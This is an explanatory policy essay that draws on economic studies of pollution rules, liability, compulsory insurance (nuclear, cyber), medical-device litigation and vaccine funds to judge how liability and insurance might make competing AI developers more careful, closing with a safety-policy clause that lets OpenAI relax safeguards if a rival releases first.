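The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits on air pollution. Counties with more dust and soot in the air than the limit allowed had to restrict their factories, while counties slightly below the limit did not. *Air Quality, Infant Mortality, and the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Chay and Greenstone, 2003) compared the two groups between 1971 and 1972 and found that both pollution and infant deaths fell more in the counties above the limit. It estimated that each 1 per cent cut in this pollution reduced infant deaths by 0.5 per cent. Another change that year could explain the result only if it affected counties just above the limit and not those just below it.

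Courts would have struggled to achieve this, because no parent could have shown which factory's smoke killed a baby.

A rule can also fail because it targets the wrong thing. *Clearing the Air?* (Auffhammer and Kellogg, 2011) studied rules on the content of petrol, which US regulators introduced in different places and years to reduce smog. The federal rules let refiners choose which compounds to remove. They chose the ones that were cheapest to remove, which contributed little to smog, and air quality did not improve. California required refiners to remove the most harmful compounds, and air quality there improved significantly.

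This suggests a risk in AI rules that let developers choose their own safety tests, because a developer in a hurry would choose whatever satisfied the regulator soonest. But California's approach worked because chemists already knew which compounds caused smog. Regulators know much less about which tests would prevent an AI catastrophe, so a detailed list of required tests could commit every developer to the wrong ones.

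### Which industries AI development resembles

Liability seems to have worked best where the person or firm that pays can prevent the harm and pays more after causing it. This is roughly true of large employers and drivers, but much less true of doctors. The table gives the closest comparison for AI on each feature that seems to matter.

| Feature | Closest comparison | Main difference from AI development |
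|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large employers | Employers pay their own workers, while AI developers would often owe strangers |
| Whether premiums reflect conduct | Individual doctors | Insurers have decades of malpractice claims to study and few claims about AI |
| How visible care is | Medicine | Doctors have much more settled practice to compare themselves with |
| Regulation already in force | Air pollution around 1970 | Scientists could already measure the pollution |

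The comparison with employers gives some reason to think liability would make AI companies more careful. An AI company can change its own procedures, and a large one without insurance would have to pay in full any judgment it could afford. For companies with insurance, the effect will depend on whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

Medicine is a less encouraging comparison because outsiders have trouble judging a doctor by the result. A patient can die after excellent care or recover after terrible care. Likewise, a dangerous model may cause no accident for years, while a developer that tested thoroughly may still have one. If courts often blame the wrong developer, other developers will learn to keep good records but learn little else from the lawsuits.

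Existing regulation affects how far these results apply to AI. Doctors and pilots need licences, the government approves aircraft designs, and police stop dangerous drivers. A study of liability in such an industry measures only the effect liability has on top of those rules. AI developers face fewer detailed safety rules, which leaves more harm for liability to prevent, so its effect might be larger. By the same reasoning, a first set of effective rules for AI might prevent more harm than another inspection of a Californian factory.

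### Competition without a prize for being first

Hardly any of these studies involve a race. Hospitals and employers compete, and some can save money by skimping on safety, but finishing a few months before their rivals doesn't usually give them a lasting lead. Drivers may hurry, but they aren't competing for billions of dollars. Makers of small planes do compete to bring out new models, but Helland and Tabarrok studied planes that had been out of the factory for many years.

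A law that changed behaviour in these industries might therefore have no effect in a race. In the earlier example of the $40 million test, suppose a reform raises a developer's chance of having to pay for an accident from 50% to 100%. Without a rival, the developer starts running the test, and an economist who compared that developer with one in a state without the reform would correctly conclude that liability works. But if running the test also means losing $150 million to a rival, the developer skips it both before and after the reform, and the economist would find no effect.

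The results for regulation may not apply to AI developers either. California's inspectors visited one employer at a time, so an inspected firm had to improve while its competitors might not. But Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, which suggests they could become safer without putting themselves at much of a disadvantage. If an inspection delayed an AI developer's release by three months, the developer could lose customers, while a factory that fits guards to its machines doesn't face the same risk.

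## Firms that cannot pay, and insurance as a remedy

A large employer has a reason to prevent injuries because it can't easily avoid paying for them. Firms in some other hazardous industries have found ways to protect their assets from claims by the people they harm.

### How firms keep their assets out of reach

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied dangers that make workers ill many years after exposure. A large firm that expects such claims can contract the dangerous work out to a small company. The small company can pay out its profits as it earns them and close before anyone falls ill, which leaves the victims without a defendant that can pay.

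US liability rules for these diseases changed in the early 1970s, so Ringleb and Wiggins looked at how many small firms entered hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20 per cent. But they counted new firms and did not observe large firms handing over dangerous work. Ordinary competition can also bring small firms into an industry after liability rises, even if every firm could pay its debts.

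*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of toxic spills, compared states that made polluters strictly liable with states that did not. After allowing for the possibility that states adopt strict liability because they have more spills, it found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe. Small firms seemed to have specialised in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown. Some firms also respond to liability by getting bigger. *Growing Out of Trouble?* found that companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if their finances were weak. These purchases may help a company survive the claims, but they do not improve the workers' health.

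*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides a clearer test. Before 1998, some federal courts made a parent company pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution if it controlled the subsidiary, while others mostly protected parents. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court settled the matter in the parents' favour, ruling that a parent had to pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with those in regions where it did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent where parents gained protection. The plants there did not produce more, but they invested less in controlling pollution.

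Having a rich parent company makes an AI subsidiary careful only if courts can reach the parent's money. A developer could put its riskiest products in a thinly funded subsidiary or license them to a start-up.

Oil and gas producers in Texas could abandon leaking wells and go bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when the state made this harder. In 2001 the legislature decided to require a bond from every producer, under which a third party pays if the producer doesn't clean up. The bonds ranged from $25,000 for a firm with a few wells to $250,000 for one with 100 or more. The rule took effect as each firm renewed its annual licence, so Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with those that did not yet.

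Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and their output fell. In an early draft, Boomhower estimated that about one producer in twenty left the industry immediately, and that the smallest 80 per cent of firms cut oil production by about 5 per cent. Larger firms with better records took over most of that production.

This is good evidence that limited assets make firms careless and that a financial requirement can correct this. However, the oil producers were not racing each other, because oil left in the ground for three months can still be sold. A similar requirement for AI might also leave fewer developers in the market, which could make a race less intense but would give the remaining companies more power.

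### How compulsory insurance changes a developer's choice

Weil would require AI developers to carry insurance for the same reason. In the earlier example, a developer with $500 million in assets skips a $40 million test that would cut the chance of a $2 billion harm from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, because testing would save it only $15 million in expected damages.

Suppose the developer must now insure against the full $2 billion. Ignoring overheads and profit, an insurer that knows the risk charges $100 million for the untested system and $40 million for the tested one. The test saves $60 million in premiums, so the developer runs it. The developer would not have bought this policy voluntarily, because the test and the cheaper policy together cost $80 million, while its expected loss without either is $25 million.

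The result depends on what the insurer knows and how it sets its prices.

| What the insurer does | Premium without the test | Premium with the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices the risk accurately | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Cannot tell who has tested | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Undercharges risky developers to win their business | $60 million | $40 million | No |
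| Refuses to cover untested systems | No policy | $40 million | Yes, if it wants to release |

The second row shows moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Without insurance, the developer gained $15 million from testing and would have run the test if it had cost $10 million, but now it gains nothing and would not run the test even at that price. An insurer can restore part of the incentive with a deductible, the first part of a loss that the customer pays. With a $200 million deductible, the developer gains $6 million from testing. Audits help more, because they let the insurer charge careful customers less than careless ones.

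Insurers can effectively reduce risk by charging riskier customers more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. When one state closed a public fund that had paid for leaks and left owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Private insurers charged more for old tanks, so owners replaced them. But an insurer can check a tank's age much more easily than an AI model's safety.

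Insurers can also stop selling cover, and if nobody sells it, a law that requires insurance becomes a ban on the activity. After Congress made polluters pay for cleaning up toxic waste in 1980, at least a dozen insurers offered pollution cover by 1983, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 about eight were left worldwide, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, and only two would insure chemical plants and similar risks.

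In a race, if the test also costs the developer $150 million in business lost to a rival, a $60 million saving on premiums is not enough to make it test. The arrangement in the last row of the table still works if both companies need insurance and every insurer insists on the test, because the requirement then works like a regulator's mandate. It fails if one company can find an insurer with weaker requirements.

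### Nuclear power

The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Utilities had been unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and no single insurer would provide it. The act directed accident claims to the operator's insurance and promised government money for larger losses, up to a cap. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

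In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a second layer of cover, to which every reactor operator in the country must contribute after an accident that exhausts the first policy. The first layer is now about $500 million per site, and the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Nobody is legally liable for more than that, though Congress has promised to consider further help. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥7.9 trillion, then roughly $70 billion, so much of the losses from a similar American accident could go uncompensated.

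Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, regards nuclear power as a success for insurance. The pool of insurers that covers nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant, and it charges more for plants that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, though he says it did not pay for the research.

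The premiums also seem to have contained useful information. A 1981 study calculated that they implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's best-known estimate was once in 20,000 years. Insurers usually add something to a premium for uncertainty, so they may not have believed that accidents were so likely. But a 1992 review of actual incidents came closer to the insurers' figure than to the government's.

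But Three Mile Island's insurance from the pool did not prevent the accident there in 1979. Operators had shared the cost of large accidents since 1975, yet it took this one to make them police each other. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body that Askell and colleagues discussed. They also founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

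The institute relies on the government too. In one case, it forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. So we can't tell from the nuclear industry what insurance would have achieved without a regulator. These companies also weren't in a race, because most American utilities had a regional monopoly when the system developed. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster competitor.

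### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches and other digital attacks. No general law requires American companies to buy it, and many insurers compete to sell it. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurance would do little to improve AI safety.

Insurers have trouble judging how secure a particular company is. Premiums depend mostly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improves its security may save little. Attackers also change their methods, which makes past claims a poor guide to future ones.

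Insurers can also reduce what they pay without preventing any harm. After a cybersecurity breach, an insurer often provides a lawyer who directs the technical investigation, so that the findings stay confidential if customers sue. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that these lawyers sometimes tell investigators not to write a report at all. This makes the company harder to sue, but the company and its insurer learn less about how to prevent the next breach. Insurers of AI developers would have the same incentive.

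Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet insurers in the American market paid out only 32 cents in claims per dollar of premiums that year. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic. But an insurer can make money without making anyone safer, and these policies were profitable partly because they excluded or limited the worst losses. His better argument is that some insurers refuse to cover a company unless it uses basic protections, such as a second login step for employees. Such a condition can reduce risk even if the insurer can't calculate by how much.

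AI resembles both nuclear power and cybersecurity. There are only a few leading AI developers, as there are few nuclear operators, so one insurer could examine each of them closely. But the technology changes quickly and criminals can misuse it, as in cybersecurity. AI inspectors would also have to work out what to inspect, because they lack the decades of engineering knowledge that nuclear inspectors rely on.

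### What AI insurance covers in 2026

Most AI developers and their customers bought their main insurance policies before insurers had thought much about AI. A policy covering professional errors may pay when a chatbot gives a client false information, and a general liability policy may pay when an AI system in a machine injures someone. The wording is often ambiguous, and courts tend to resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour.

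Insurers have therefore started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. Others, including Munich Re and several start-ups, among them Trout's employer, sell policies designed for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes major insurers testing cover for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. Tran expects private insurance to work best for harms like these, where the victims are easy to identify and their losses are easy to measure. For disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident, governments usually have to share the cost.

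The new policies cover small and medium-sized losses. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. So if someone used a model to help shut down a power grid, its developer would probably have to pay any damages itself. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower.

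### Whether the leading developers could pay

Trout thinks insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much. In 2025 he thought that smaller start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors were willing to help.

Those two companies are now much richer. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*, Reuters (2026) cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Either company could probably survive a $20 billion judgment today, though it might have to pay over several years.

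But $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can cover, not an estimate of what an AI accident might cost. The table lists some larger losses for comparison.

| Event | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | $80 billion, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion |
| Imagined cyberattack on the payments system (Lloyd's of London, 2023) | $1.1 trillion in the United States over five years |
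| Covid-19 in the United States (Cutler and Summers, 2020) | $16 trillion |

OpenAI's hoped-for $30 billion would cover less than half of the first loss. The second roughly equals the entire surplus of American property and liability insurers, about $1.1 trillion in 2023. No company could come close to covering the third. A court might hold a developer responsible for only part of such a loss, but even a tenth of the Covid-19 figure would be more than OpenAI is worth.

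Market values also overstate what victims could collect. OpenAI's value depends on the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less from a company whose model had just caused a disaster, so it could not sell itself for $1.4 trillion to pay its victims.

Smaller companies could pay even less, and they may be able to cause nearly as much harm if they can obtain a powerful model.

### Trout's case for a specialised insurer

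Trout doesn't think limited assets are the main reason developers take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it fits the theoretical result that a large enough prize outweighs any damages a company can pay.

He first looks for reasons why companies in an industry take too little care, since insurance can improve safety only if such a problem already exists. He then asks whether insurers would be able and willing to correct the problem by enough to make up for moral hazard.

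One problem he finds in AI is the race for market share, which he argues increases total research spending but shifts it away from preventing catastrophes. Customers notice when a model makes fewer false statements, so a developer can win business by reducing them, but customers don't notice a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. Start-ups that are losing money have another reason to hurry, because they are more likely to run out of cash than to be sued out of business. They therefore spend on what keeps investors interested.

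He supports this with news reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey does not show whether competition is to blame.

Trout finds other problems. Rivals can copy safety research, so no company gets the full benefit of paying for it. One company's accident could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident.

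He accepts that accurate premiums would not remove the first-mover incentive, because each developer would still face the same choice between speed and safety. He expects insurers to help in other ways, by setting minimum requirements and paying for safety research. An insurer that covers all the competitors has no interest in which of them wins.

This wouldn't happen if a broad mandate made many companies buy, say, $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use captives (insurance companies they own), and nobody independent would examine them.

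Trout prefers to require insurance only of the few developers of the most advanced models, and only for named catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from a financially strong insurer that it did not own. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, but he expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

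His employer could gain from a law that increased demand for AI insurance. But he opposes requiring insurance for everyday accidents, which AI insurance start-ups now cover, and his plan would give most of the new business to a single mutual or pool.

### How much a narrow mandate could slow a race

At a premium of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, that is about one day's sales. Even if the insurer halved the premium for a developer that tested for three more months, the discount would be too small to change the release date. The plan could slow a race only through conditions that the insurer imposed on every developer at once.

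A policy for $2 billion also gives the insurer little reason to care about harm above that amount. Suppose a precaution would cost $100 million and cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the insurer only $10 million. A mutual would have particular trouble insisting on the precaution, because the developers that own the mutual would have to pay for it. Trout thinks that safety efforts probably don't depend much on the amount of cover once it is high enough, and that many precautions prevent both moderate and extreme disasters. That may be true of some precautions, but the insurer's savings would not justify the cost of this one.

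The usual American negligence rule could make matters worse. If courts judge developers by what others in the industry do, an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping standards low. It would want every developer to meet the current standard but might not want any to raise it. Trout therefore thinks that compulsory insurance works better with strict liability.

A specialised insurer could still be useful, because it would employ people solely to study these risks and could demand information that developers would not show to each other. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing matter less here, since the insurer could require a test without knowing exactly how much safer the test made the model. But an insurer that could stop any leading developer from releasing a model by refusing to cover it would have much the same power as a licensing agency. A legislature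 would have to decide who supervised the insurer and what would happen if it refused to cover any developer at all.

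## Statistical studies and company surveys on the pace of new products

Fear of lawsuits can delay a new product, and so can conditions set by an insurer or regulator. The value of the delay depends on how the developer uses it. In a hypothetical case, releasing a system now would cause $100 million of expected harm, and waiting six months would cost users $50 million in lost benefits. If the developer spends the six months on testing that cuts expected harm to $20 million, the delay is worth $30 million to society. If its lawyers hold the system back until a court decides another case, and nobody makes it safer in the meantime, the delay costs society $50 million.

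A company may also abandon a useful product. Economists can't tell these outcomes apart by counting new products, so they have also looked at research spending, patents and injuries.

### Liability costs and research spending

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to research how to prevent them, but only if the product is still worth selling. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year before damages, and $20 million of safety research would halve the damages. If the company expects to pay $30 million in damages, the research would save only $15 million, so the company doesn't do it. If it expects to pay $60 million, it does the research. If it expects to pay $200 million, it would still owe $100 million after doing the research, so it drops the product.

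Dropping the product may be right, since it does more harm than its maker earns. The exception is when it also brings large benefits to people who don't pay for them, like the medical feature in Ramakrishnan's example.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that, at low and moderate liability costs, American manufacturers with higher costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the sample average, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, so a company that would have spent 4 per cent of its sales on research spent 4.6 per cent. At very high costs, liability reduced this share. According to Geistfeld, ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

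The effect was stronger for research on products than on production methods. That fits the importance of design-defect claims in American product liability, which a company can reduce by changing what it sells.

This study compares different companies rather than the same companies before and after a change in the law. Companies with new products also had higher insurance costs, so innovation may have caused some of the liability costs rather than the other way round. A 15 per cent increase in research does not necessarily mean that safety research increased by the same proportion.

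### Damage caps and medical device patents

Changes in state law provide a better test. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that inventors patented fewer medical devices where state caps on damages for pain and suffering were in force. In a 2016 draft, they put the reduction at about 14 per cent, or about four patents a year for a typical state, mostly appearing after five years.

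Their explanation concerns doctors rather than manufacturers. A doctor who fears a lawsuit will buy a device that makes a bad result less likely, such as a better monitor. A cap reduces that fear, so inventors have less reason to develop such devices. But doctors may also avoid a promising but risky new device for fear of being sued, and a cap should encourage them to try it. The fall in patents suggests that the first effect was larger.

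The details mostly support this account. Patenting fell most in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and only a little in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall. It's a little surprising that the law in an inventor's own state mattered so much, since device makers sell across the country. But many inventors of medical devices are practising doctors, and they accounted for a sizeable part of the effect.

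Patents don't show whether patients benefited. Caps had no clear effect on the patents that later inventors cited most, which are usually the most valuable, or on those they cited least. Some of the missing devices may have protected doctors from lawsuits without doing much for patients, like the unnecessary tests that military doctors ordered.

If the same mechanism works for AI, hospitals and banks that are liable for how they use models would pay more for safer ones. Their liability could therefore encourage developers to build safer models, but it would do less to protect strangers.

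### What happens during a lawsuit

Actual lawsuits delay products, although the prospect of being sued may encourage research. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced large consolidated lawsuits involving 215,483 individual cases.

In years without litigation, these firms applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell something new in the affected product categories about 37 per cent of the time. During litigation, which usually lasted about seven years, that rate fell by about 40 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. Competitors in the same categories, who had not been sued, slowed down about half as much. The sued firms did not slow down in other categories or patent less.

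The firms' applications stayed low until their lawsuits ended, whether the lawsuits were long or short, and recovered about two years later. If the firms had been using the time to make their devices safer, those in longer lawsuits should have started releasing products again before the lawsuits ended. Galasso and Luo think that firms were partly waiting for the courts. A company that redesigns a device during a lawsuit may help the plaintiffs show that the old design was defective, so its lawyers may advise against it. Some of the delay therefore kept safer designs from patients.

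Safety did seem to improve. Firms filed more safety-related patents during litigation, and the devices they introduced during and after it led to fewer reports of injury or death. But Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so lower sales could also explain why there were fewer reports. They also found that serious events made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Low sales are a weaker explanation for that, though doctors may have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients.

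The size of the slowdown is uncertain, partly because bad publicity could cause both lawsuits and a fall in new products. When Galasso and Luo compared devices within very narrow groups, the estimated slowdown was half the original size and statistically weaker. Two other methods produced estimates larger than the original.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of medical device file 5.8 million reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public could not see. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden ones did. Several proposed laws would require AI developers to report incidents. Public reports would help victims' lawyers find cases, making liability a stronger threat, while reports seen only by a regulator would do little to help anyone sue.

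The other method used *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides most state claims about the design of medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over these devices became less common than lawsuits over other high-risk devices, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with a fall in new products. In effect, the ruling gave manufacturers a compliance defence only for devices that had passed this review.

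The most interesting result for racing may be that competitors also slowed down. A developer in a lawsuit would lose less of its lead if its rivals also became cautious, though it would still lose some if they slowed only half as much.

### When suppliers leave

Lawsuits can do more damage when they reach a company that earns little from a product and can't make it safer. DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, a maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from them. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could pay. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million, or more than $60,000 per lawsuit.

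DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after patients had also begun suing over silicone breast implants. About 60 per cent of the suppliers that answered an industry survey were unwilling to supply implant makers. Implants brought in a tiny fraction of these companies' revenue, so they gave up very little.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the result would not simply reflect inventors avoiding products that had failed. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that patents on the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices after 1990. Patenting fell more among American inventors than among foreign ones, who could more easily buy from foreign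 suppliers. This supports the view that a shortage of materials caused the decline, because bad publicity about implants should have affected both groups. Research on polymers did not fall.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of materials from most of these lawsuits, provided they had not helped design or make the implant. Implant patents gradually recovered four or five years later. They did not rise above their usual level to make up for the missing years, which suggests that some inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration of the law's effect, not a precise estimate of it. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not subtract the harm from injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

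AI start-ups often build products on a large company's model, and many of them, like Vitek, would be unable to pay damages. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw for this reason. A model developer that earned $5,000 a year from a small medical start-up would have little reason to risk a lawsuit over it. A cloud company that earns billions from a leading AI developer would be much less likely to withdraw. Suppliers' fear of liability could therefore drive small AI companies out of the market without slowing the largest.

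The developer of a general-purpose model also usually has more control over safety than DuPont had. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, whereas DuPont sold a raw material and left testing to the implant makers. Liability protection like that given to suppliers in 1998 therefore suits a chip supplier better than a model developer.

### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, American parents began suing the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They claimed that the whooping cough component had caused brain damage, which later research largely failed to confirm. Lawsuits rose from one in 1979 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. In 1984 two of the three main suppliers stopped selling the vaccine, one of them temporarily, and the government advised doctors to postpone booster doses. A dose had cost less than 50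 cents in 1982, but in 1986 Lederle, which had stayed in the market, raised its price to $11.40 and attributed $8 of this to liability.

Manning, an economist, found that liability had reduced demand for childhood vaccines, and concluded that parents placed no value on the right to sue that came with the higher price. Geistfeld replies that this doesn't follow, because buyers who underestimate a danger will also undervalue protection against it. He thinks we should ask instead whether the higher price bought enough safety. It probably didn't if the vaccine had not caused most of the injuries in the lawsuits.

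In 1986 Congress created a no-fault fund, which opened in 1988 and replaced most of these lawsuits. Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If certain injuries appear within a set time after a vaccination, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused them. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that they can't sue over a vaccine's design at all. The fund pays awards from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

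The fund pays victims more reliably than lawsuits did and gives manufacturers a predictable cost. But the tax is the same for every manufacturer, so a company doesn't save money by making its vaccine safer. Pressure to improve safety has to come mainly from the FDA and from doctors who choose between vaccines. In the 1990s, American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, about a decade after Japan. We can't tell whether the threat of lawsuits would have sped up the switch.

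It is also hard to tell how much the protection encouraged new vaccines. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that three policy changes together were followed by a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the protection from lawsuits, but the other two increased demand for vaccines directly.

A fund for AI accidents could help victims who can't find out which model harmed them. If it were financed by a flat levy, it would discourage racing no more than an insurer that can't tell which developers have tested their models. A levy based on test results would discourage racing somewhat, but someone would have to decide which tests count.

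Vaccines are also an unusually strong case for protecting manufacturers from liability. A vaccinated child protects other children, so much of the benefit goes to people who didn't buy the vaccine. Much of the potential harm from the most dangerous AI systems would likewise fall on people who didn't buy them.

### What companies say about liability

Companies know why they delayed or cancelled a product, which economists can't learn from patent data, but companies also have reasons to give misleading survey answers.

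For *Designing Safer Products* (1983), a report for the research institute RAND, Eads and Reuter interviewed nine large manufacturers. They concluded that liability influenced product design more than regulation or pressure from customers did. It gave designers a reason to be careful, but very little guidance on how to do so or how careful to be. This fits the theory that uncertainty about how courts will rule can lead firms to take either too little care or too much. The interviews are also good evidence that managers pay attention to liability, though nine large companies can't represent a whole economy, and managers were unlikely to admit that their companies ignored safety unless they were sued.

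Three surveys followed later in the 1980s, when American companies were struggling to buy liability insurance and many wanted Congress to limit lawsuits. In 1987, the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder International interviewed 101 senior executives at the country's largest listed companies. Over half said liability had led their companies to add safety features, and over half said it had increased their research spending. About 20 per cent said it had stopped them from introducing new products.

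The Conference Board, a business research group, published two surveys that people have used on opposite sides of the debate. In the first, from 1987, risk managers at large companies said liability had led to safer products and clearer warnings but had hardly affected sales or jobs. In the second, from 1988, chief executives described much more damage, including products their companies had withdrawn or never introduced.

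Risk managers and chief executives may both have answered honestly. Risk managers deal with claims and insurance every week, while chief executives are more likely to remember a promising product that lawyers stopped. But chief executives also spoke for their companies in politics and had more to gain from convincing Congress that lawsuits were ruining American industry.

Geistfeld considers the Egon Zehnder survey the most reliable of the three because most of the executives it approached took part, while few companies answered the Conference Board. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 companies and only 100 reply, of which 40 say that they have dropped a product because of liability. The true share could be anything from 4 per cent, if none of the others had done so, to 94 per cent, if all of them had. Companies with a grievance are more likely to reply, so the true share is probably below 40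 per cent, but there is no way to work out from the replies how far below.

The wording of survey results matters as much. Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 products each, and 20 of the companies each drop one product because of liability. A survey could accurately report that liability led 20 per cent of companies to withdraw products, or that it removed 0.02 per cent of products. Neither figure shows whether the products were dangerous. A company that dropped a lawnmower because it threw stones at people would give the same answer as one that dropped a good vaccine.

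Surveys about AI have the same problems. In 2020 the polling company Ipsos, working for the European Commission, asked more than 9,000 European companies about obstacles to using AI. A third named liability for damage as a major obstacle, while 57 per cent named the difficulty of hiring skilled staff and 52 per cent named the cost. Among companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started, 43 per cent named liability, making it the most commonly named obstacle outside the company.

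This answer is ambiguous because a company that buys an AI system may fear that its customers will sue it, and so want less liability, or fear that it could not recover its own losses from the developer, and so want more. The Commission cited the 43 per cent figure in 2022 to support a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. An industry lobbyist could have cited the same figure against the directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025.

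In a survey that the Geneva Association published in 2025, more than 90 per cent of about 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries wanted cover for the risks of generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. The Geneva Association is the insurance industry's own research body, and the respondents were not committing to buy anything. The result still suggests that businesses using AI take the risk of losses seriously, but the respondents were mostly customers of AI companies, so their answers are little evidence of whether a developer in a race would delay a release.

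Trade associations' claims deserve similar caution. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, says that investors who pay for lawsuits against its members discourage innovation. In Galasso and Luo's data, new products became less common, but only in the product categories under litigation, and only until shortly after the litigation ended.

A survey of AI developers could avoid some of these problems by asking about particular decisions instead of general worries. It could ask when each company planned to release its last three models, when it released them, and what its staff did in between. If a company attributed a delay to fear of liability, an independent researcher could check its internal test records to see whether the model became safer during the delay.

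## The record of AI developers so far

Without such a survey, some of the best evidence that AI companies race comes from their own safety policies, which set out what each will do as its models become more dangerous. Some of these policies let the company use weaker safeguards if a rival does so first.

### Safety policies that make an exception for rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

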